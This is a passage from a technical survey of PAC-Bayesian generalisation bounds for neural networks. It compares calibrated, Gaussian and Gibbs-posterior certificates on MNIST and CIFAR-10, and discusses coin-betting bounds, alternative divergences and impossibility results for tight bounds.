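| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 500 | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
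| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 hidden layers of 1,500 | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 hidden layers of 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 |

All the calibrated bounds are above the test errors, and some are close to them. On both data sets, the bounds at β = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the idea that losses at high temperature predict generalisation at low temperature, although there were only three networks per data set and the two fully connected ones had similar test errors.

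The pattern was the same on SVHN with 8,000 examples, where the factor was 0.14 for a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and 0.17 for VGG-16. Experiments with 2,000 examples, full-gradient updates and other losses gave factors between 0.34 and 0.59. Over ten random seeds, the factor for the two-layer networks was 0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The calibration is therefore reproducible, but this does not show its assumption is correct.

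The closest bound, 0.038 for LeNet-5, depends most heavily on calibration. LeNet-5 has only about 100,000 weights and fitted random labels poorly. When the training error on random labels is higher, a smaller divergence permits a true error of one half, which lowers r. Without its calibration factor of 0.08, the bound would be 0.37 if the training error on the true labels was zero, or 0.19 if it was 0.01. For the two-layer MNIST network, whose factor was 0.77, removing calibration would raise the bound only from 0.086 to about 0.11.

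Maurer and colleagues also trained the same networks with ordinary SGD. Test errors were between 0.031 and 0.036 on MNIST and between 0.093 and 0.142 on CIFAR-10, all below the corresponding SGLD bounds. The researchers suggest that the bounds may transfer to SGD as the zero-temperature limit, but call this evidence preliminary.

### Results on the full MNIST task

Maurer and colleagues also compared their method with the certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on all ten MNIST classes, using the same architectures and data-independent priors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train a Gaussian posterior by minimising a bound. The table includes their lowest certificates and their results for an objective that gives the divergence a tenth of its usual weight.

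| Network and method | Training error | Test error | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, quadratic bound | 0.0951 | 0.0921 | 0.3155 |
| Fully connected, reduced divergence weight | 0.0235 | 0.0293 | 0.5516 |
| Fully connected, area method | 0.0118 | 0.0338 | 0.2470 |
| Convolutional, quadratic bound | 0.0535 | 0.0513 | 0.2165 |
| Convolutional, reduced divergence weight | 0.0120 | 0.0154 | 0.3645 |
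| Convolutional, area method | 0.0032 | 0.0182 | 0.2025 |

The area method gives the lowest bound for both architectures, and roughly halves the bound for networks with similar test errors. The improvement over the quadratic bound comes from lower training error. Inverting the binary KL gives a divergence per example of about 0.23 for the fully connected network and 0.21 for the convolutional one under the area method, compared with 0.14 and 0.10 for the Gaussian posteriors. For the convolutional network, the difference between bound and test error increased from 0.165 to 0.184. The Gaussian certificates also follow from a theorem, while the area method's values depend on the calibration assumption.

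Ujváry and colleagues had obtained a lower value on the same task without calibration. They sampled a small fully connected network at β = n = 60,000 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose distant moves and then accepts or rejects them. The test error was 0.069 and the bound was 0.176 at 95% confidence. A Gaussian posterior for the same network had a test error of 0.120 and a bound of 0.207.

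The value of 0.176 assumes that the chains had converged and that widely spaced draws were independent, which diagnostics can support but not prove. It also uses the trapezium rule. A more conservative version avoids temperature integration because, for any distribution Q,

−ln Z_β ≤ β L̂(Q,S) + KL(Q,π)

where L̂ is the average of the training loss that defines the Gibbs posterior. Taking Q to be the trained Gaussian makes the right side easy to estimate from independent draws. The resulting bound is 0.188, still below the Gaussian's own 0.207. It needs samples only from the final Gibbs posterior, and it tolerates some sampling error as long as the sampled distribution is not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is.

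## How tight the bounds can be

On MNIST, the most conservative certificate of Ujváry and colleagues was 0.188, while the sampled networks had a test error of 0.069. The difference could come from the comparator and its ln(2√n) term, the divergence, the choice of posterior, or a limit on how tight any PAC-Bayesian bound can be.

Which of these matters most depends on the sample size. In the earlier case with 60,000 examples, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 500, the binary KL bound is 0.0439. Removing ln(2√n) would lower it to 0.0437, while removing the divergence would lower it to 0.0225. With 30 examples, an empirical risk of 0.02, a divergence of 1 and δ = 0.1, removing ln(2√n) would lower the bound from 0.232 to 0.161.

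### A floor under every comparator

In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Andrew Foong and colleagues asked how low the general theorem of Germain and colleagues can go if one is free to pick any convex comparator. On every sample, the resulting limit on the true risk is at least

kl⁻¹( L̂(Q,S), [KL(Q,π) + ln(1/δ)]/n )

The floor is the binary KL bound without the ln(2√n) term. Because it holds for every sample, it also holds on average, for any data distribution, prior and learning algorithm. If a computed bound is already close to the floor, no other comparator would have improved it much.

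When the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero and the floor becomes kl⁻¹(L̂, ln(1/δ)/n). This is the standard Chernoff test-set bound for a predictor chosen without the n examples. A learner that keeps its prior has learned nothing from these examples, so they serve as a test set.

A sharper test-set bound exists for the 0–1 loss because the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. This bound is the largest true risk at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is at least δ. With one error on 18 test examples and δ = 0.1, the binomial bound is 0.199, the Chernoff bound is 0.244, and the binary KL bound with posterior equal to prior is 0.347. No choice of comparator can close the gap between the Chernoff and binomial bounds.

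### The open question about ln(2√n)

Nobody has proved that the floor is itself a valid bound. The question is whether, with probability at least 1−δ, the inequality

kl( L̂(Q,S), L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q,π) + ln(1/δ) ]/n

holds for all Q at once. John Langford posed it in 2002. Two special cases are known. For a single Q fixed in advance, the inequality follows from the Chernoff bound. If the hypotheses are countable and each posterior puts all its weight on one of them, it follows from a union bound weighted by the prior. The difficulty lies with posteriors that spread their weight in a way that depends on the sample.

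Foong and colleagues approached this by asking whether, for every data distribution, there is some comparator, fixed in advance, whose bound equals the floor on average. If so, the inequality is valid, because a bound that never falls below the floor can equal it on average only by equaling it on almost every sample. If not, Langford's question stays open, since another kind of proof might still work.

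Their numerical evidence suggests that the answer is yes. They used a small neural network, constrained to be convex, as the comparator, and trained it on cases where the empirical risk and divergence took one of two pairs of values at random. The trained comparator's average bound came very close to the floor. In one of these tests, no single Catoni bound did as well as the binary KL bound, because the best λ differed greatly between the two pairs.

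In a February 2024 version of their paper, Hellström and Guedj still describe the inequality as unproven.

### Learned priors and comparators on 30 examples

Every example held out for a test set is one fewer to learn from, which matters when data is scarce. PAC-Bayes doesn't require holding out examples, so it has the best chance of beating a test set when samples are small. Foong and colleagues tried to make both methods as tight as possible on artificial tasks with 30 or 60 examples. Each task was to classify points on a line, with labels obtained by thresholding a random smooth function.

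They generated 80,000 such tasks and used them to train networks that map a data set to a Gaussian prior and posterior. Some versions also learned the comparator. For the test-set bounds, they trained a separate learner to minimise test error. They then compared the average bounds at δ = 0.1 on 1,024 new tasks, using different splits of the data.

The learned comparator, the best Catoni bound and the floor gave almost identical values, so the comparator no longer loosened the bound. The binary KL bound was the loosest because of its logarithm. When 40% of the data was used to train the prior, the Catoni and learned bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial test-set bound with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing was tighter still.

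However, the predictor with the best guarantee did not have the lowest true risk. At the 40% split, the true risk of the test-set learner was about twice that of the PAC-Bayesian learner, which could train its posterior on all 30 examples. The experiment also favours PAC-Bayes by tuning the prior on 80,000 similar tasks, which practitioners rarely have. Foong and colleagues leave open whether some PAC-Bayesian bound reduces to the binomial bound when the posterior equals the prior. Such a bound would need a proof that does not rely on the general theorem.

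### Betting on individual losses

The floor applies to comparators, which depend only on the average losses. A function F that uses each of the n losses separately can give a tighter bound. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a function from a gambling game.

Fix a hypothesis h and let a gambler start with one unit of money. Before each example, the gambler stakes a fraction λ on the loss being above L(h), so the example multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(ℓ(h,zᵢ) − L(h)). The game is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Take F to be the logarithm of the wealth under the best fixed λ in hindsight:

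F(h,S) = max_λ Σᵢ ln( 1 + λ(ℓ(h,zᵢ) − L(h)) )

where λ ranges from −1/(1−L(h)) to 1/L(h). Nobody knows the best λ in advance, but a known betting strategy always ends with at least a fraction 1/R(n) of the best wealth, where R(n) = √π Γ(n+1)/Γ(n+½), or about √(πn). The exponential moment ξ is therefore at most R(n), and with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q,

E_{h∼Q} F(h,S) ≤ KL(Q,π) + ln( R(n)/δ )

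The bound also holds for all sample sizes at once, because a gambler who starts with wealth 1 in a fair game has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The logarithmic term remains, with R(n) equal to 434 at n = 60,000, compared with 490 for 2√n.

The betting bound's gain over the binary KL bound comes from losses strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose every hypothesis in the posterior has a loss of 0.3 on each of 100 examples, with a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05. The binary KL bound treats this like 30 errors in 100 and limits the true risk to 0.53. The betting bound accounts for the lack of variation in the losses and limits the risk to 0.37.

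For the 0–1 loss, F equals n·kl(L̂(h,S), L(h)), and its only remaining advantage is that the average over hypotheses stays outside the divergence. If half the posterior has an empirical risk of 0 and the other half 0.2, and the right side of the bound is 0.01 per example, this lowers the upper limit on the average true risk from 0.148 to 0.144. The improvement is almost zero if all networks in the posterior have about the same error.

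Jang and colleagues tested the bound on simple synthetic problems with up to 32,768 examples, where it was consistently tighter than four earlier kinds of PAC-Bayesian bound. For a neural network, one would have to estimate the average of F from random draws. Their procedure for this multiplies the right side by e, about 2.7. In the example with a divergence of 500, this would raise the limit on the error rate from 0.044 to about 0.066. They also suggest using around n² draws, which for MNIST would mean 3.6 billion networks.

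### Replacing the KL divergence

Almost all high-probability PAC-Bayesian bounds contain the KL divergence, which a small part of the posterior can dominate. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a measure that is less sensitive to such parts. With r(h) for the density ratio dQ/dπ(h), it is

D(Q,π;c) = E_{h∼π} |r(h) − 1| √( ln(1 + c²(r(h) − 1)²) )

They name it the ZCP divergence after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, whose work on online learning inspired it. With probability at least 1−2δ, for all n and all Q,

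L(Q) − L̂(Q,S) ≤ [ √2·D(Q,π; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √(ln(2√n/δ)) ] / √n

The proof bounds the product of the gap and r(h) − 1 by a function of the gap plus a function of r(h) − 1. The betting argument then controls the function of the gap.

The new divergence is at most of order √(KL·TV) + TV√(ln c), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under Q and π. Since TV never exceeds 1, the new bound is at most a constant factor larger than the square-root bound. The published inequality is missing a factor of 2 on its second term. For example, it fails at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 when the prior is uniform and the posterior is uniform over half of the prior's support.

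For example, a posterior might keep 98% of its weight where the prior had it and move 2% to a hypothesis with almost no prior probability, where the log density ratio is 25,000. The KL divergence is then 0.02 × 25,000 = 500. The square-root bound depends on √500 ≈ 22, while the main part of the ZCP divergence is 0.02 × √(2 × 25,000) ≈ 4.5. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, using the ZCP divergence lowers the limit on the gap from 0.065 to 0.047.

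The ordinary bound can be even tighter here. It holds for all posteriors at once, so one can apply it separately to the two parts of the posterior and average the results. The part that moved has weight 0.02 and a gap of at most 0.46, so it contributes 0.009. The other part contributes another 0.009, for a total of 0.018. In this example, the KL divergence is loose only if one uses a single divergence for the whole posterior.

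Kuzborskij and colleagues give a continuous example with the same structure, in which the posterior mixes the Gaussian prior with a small amount of a much wider Gaussian. Trained networks differ from this example. When a Gaussian posterior has a divergence of 500 from a prior of the same width, the two barely overlap and TV is close to 1. The square-root bound then stays at 0.065, while the new bound is about 0.23 because its constants are larger. Kuzborskij and colleagues also derive a version for the binary KL, with a weaker improvement, and leave open which divergence is best.

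### What Gaussian posteriors cost

The choice of posterior matters more for networks. Ujváry and colleagues compared Gaussian and sampled Gibbs posteriors on the full MNIST task and on two simpler versions, one that separates odd from even digits and one that shrinks the images to 14×14 pixels.

The table gives their results with 60,000 examples. The published bounds include a correction for drawing a limited number of networks. Since drawing more from a Gaussian takes little computation, the last column leaves out this correction and gives the binary KL bound calculated from the printed errors and divergences.

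| Data | Posterior | Training error | Divergence per example | Published bound | Bound without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST | Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.011 | 0.164 | 0.145 |
| Two-class MNIST | Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| MNIST, 14×14 pixels | Gaussian | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.238 | 0.204 |
| MNIST, 14×14 pixels | Gibbs | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.186 | 0.161 |
| MNIST | Gaussian | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.207 | 0.199 |
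| MNIST | Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.149 |

Restricting the posterior to Gaussians raises the bound by four to five percentage points. The Gibbs posteriors are further from the prior, but they make about half as many training errors. A Gaussian with independent weights can't match the shape of the curved low-loss regions, so it has either more training errors or a much larger divergence from the prior.

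The Gibbs posterior's advantage was smaller with 30,000 examples, where the published bounds on full MNIST were 0.230 for the Gaussian posterior and 0.225 for the Gibbs posterior. The most conservative version of the Gibbs bound was still below the Gaussian bound in all six comparisons.

These results contradict a common view that Gaussian approximations lose little. Alquier and two co-authors had proved that the best Gaussian approximation concentrates on low-loss predictors at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior. Ujváry and colleagues point out that this proof covers only linear classification with two classes, and that training may not find the best Gaussian. Their figures may understate how much the Gaussian approximation loses, because they sampled the Gibbs posterior for cross-entropy at β = n, which minimises a looser bound than the one they report.

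Even with the Gibbs posterior, the calculated bound on full MNIST is 0.149, while the test error is 0.069. Nearly all of this difference comes from the divergence, which a better prior could reduce.

### A simple task with an unlimited divergence

For some tasks, no prior fixed before seeing the sample gives a tight bound. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, study classifiers on the real line that output 1 for every input above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Learning a threshold with error ε and confidence 1−δ takes only about ln(1/δ)/ε examples. Yet they prove that, for every algorithm that learns thresholds, some noise-free data distribution makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large, even if the analyst knows that distribution when choosing the prior.

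For example, one algorithm draws the threshold uniformly between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Suppose half the inputs are 0, with label 0, and the rest are spread evenly over the points 1/1000, 1/1000², and so on up to 1/1000^N, all with label 1. If the smallest positive input in the sample is 1/1000^K, the threshold almost always lies between that point and the next smaller one, so K can be inferred from the threshold.

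The true risk is about 1/n. But K varies over roughly N/n values from sample to sample, and the prior has to divide its weight among them, so the divergence is about ln(N/n). Increasing N raises the divergence without limit but does not change the risk.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper analyses a bound far from the tightest available. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's binary KL bound can fail too. In their example, a sharper comparator would eventually stop helping, because the divergence between posterior and prior has no upper limit.

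The impossibility result concerns priors fixed before the sample is seen, and a prior that depends on the sample avoids the problem. With 1,000 examples, one can learn the threshold from half of them and use it as both prior and posterior for the other half, which makes the divergence zero. If the threshold makes no errors on the remaining 500 examples, the binary KL bound is 0.0135 at δ = 0.05 for any distribution. The general inequality of Rivasplata and colleagues also allows a prior based on all 1,000 examples, provided that ξ has a known upper bound.

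### Bounds that would be tight for every distribution

A second impossibility result covers a much wider range of bounds. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that no bound computed from the sample and the learned hypothesis alone can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and all data distributions. The result applies to networks so flexible that no algorithm can learn every labelling they can represent.

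An algorithm can pick, among all hypotheses with zero training error, the one with the lowest bound. If the bound always holds, this algorithm's true risk is below that bound, which is no larger than the bound for the correct labelling. But no algorithm can learn every distribution, so on some distributions this one must have a high true risk. On those distributions, the bound for the correct labelling is also high, even though that labelling has zero true risk. The bound is therefore very loose for any algorithm that outputs the correct labelling.

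The quantitative version uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. If n is at most d/2, any estimate of the true risk is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. To see where 1/8 comes from, suppose the sample covers half of d equally likely inputs. A hypothesis that fits the sample could have a risk of 0 if it is right on all the other inputs, or 1/4 if it does no better than guessing on them. The sample and the hypothesis look the same in both cases, so the safest estimate is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 either way.

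Experiments show a similar lack of reliability. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million comparisons between trained networks, using 24 measures meant to predict the generalisation gap. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. But each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

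Gastpar and colleagues show that making a bound depend on the algorithm helps only partly, using an example based on parities. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. With 50 examples of 100-bit inputs, at least 2⁵⁰ parities fit the data. Suppose an algorithm reliably learns some large subset of the parities. If the true parity lies outside the subset, a member of the subset may still fit the sample, and the algorithm will choose that one. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so the true risk is 0 if the algorithm chose the true parity and 1/2 if it did not. Both cases can produce the same sample, so any estimate of the risk is off by at least 1/4 in one of them. For an analogous task with 11 classes, the estimate is off by at least 0.45.

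A bound can still be tight for a particular algorithm on particular distributions, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on such bounds. PAC-Bayesian bounds can be of this kind, since they are tight when training ends near the prior and loose otherwise. Every certificate remains valid, but the theorem implies that a tight certificate for one task relies on a prior that suits that task, and that the same prior must give loose certificates on many others. Gastpar and colleagues count several PAC-Bayesian measures among the bounds their first theorem covers, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about which bounds belong there.

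Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reviewed both the negative results and the non-vacuous bounds. They consider it unclear whether theories of this type explain why practical networks avoid overfitting. They also argue that past experience cannot fully justify preferring some hypotheses over others, because learning from past tasks itself requires such a preference. They propose favouring short programs, with length measured relative to the information already available.

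### Exact limits for one learning rule

The worst case can be calculated exactly for at least one PAC-Bayesian algorithm. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the posterior that minimises

n·H(L̂(Q,S)) + λ KL(Q,π)

subject to a training error of at most 1/2. H is the binary entropy, and both terms are in bits. A larger λ keeps the posterior closer to the prior. They assume that some distribution with a true risk of L* lies within 10 bits of the prior, and ask how high the true risk of the chosen posterior can remain as the sample grows.

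At λ = 1, which corresponds to a form of Bayesian inference with an estimated noise rate, Zhu and colleagues prove that the true risk is at most 1 − 2^{−H(L*)} as the sample grows. They also construct distributions for which the risk comes arbitrarily close to this limit, so a better analysis cannot lower it. If L* is 0.1, for example, the true risk can stay close to 0.28 however much data the learner has.

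The excess disappears if λ grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice of λ in this analysis is about √(n/(KL(Q*,π) + log n)), where Q* is the distribution with risk L*. The true risk then exceeds L* by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.
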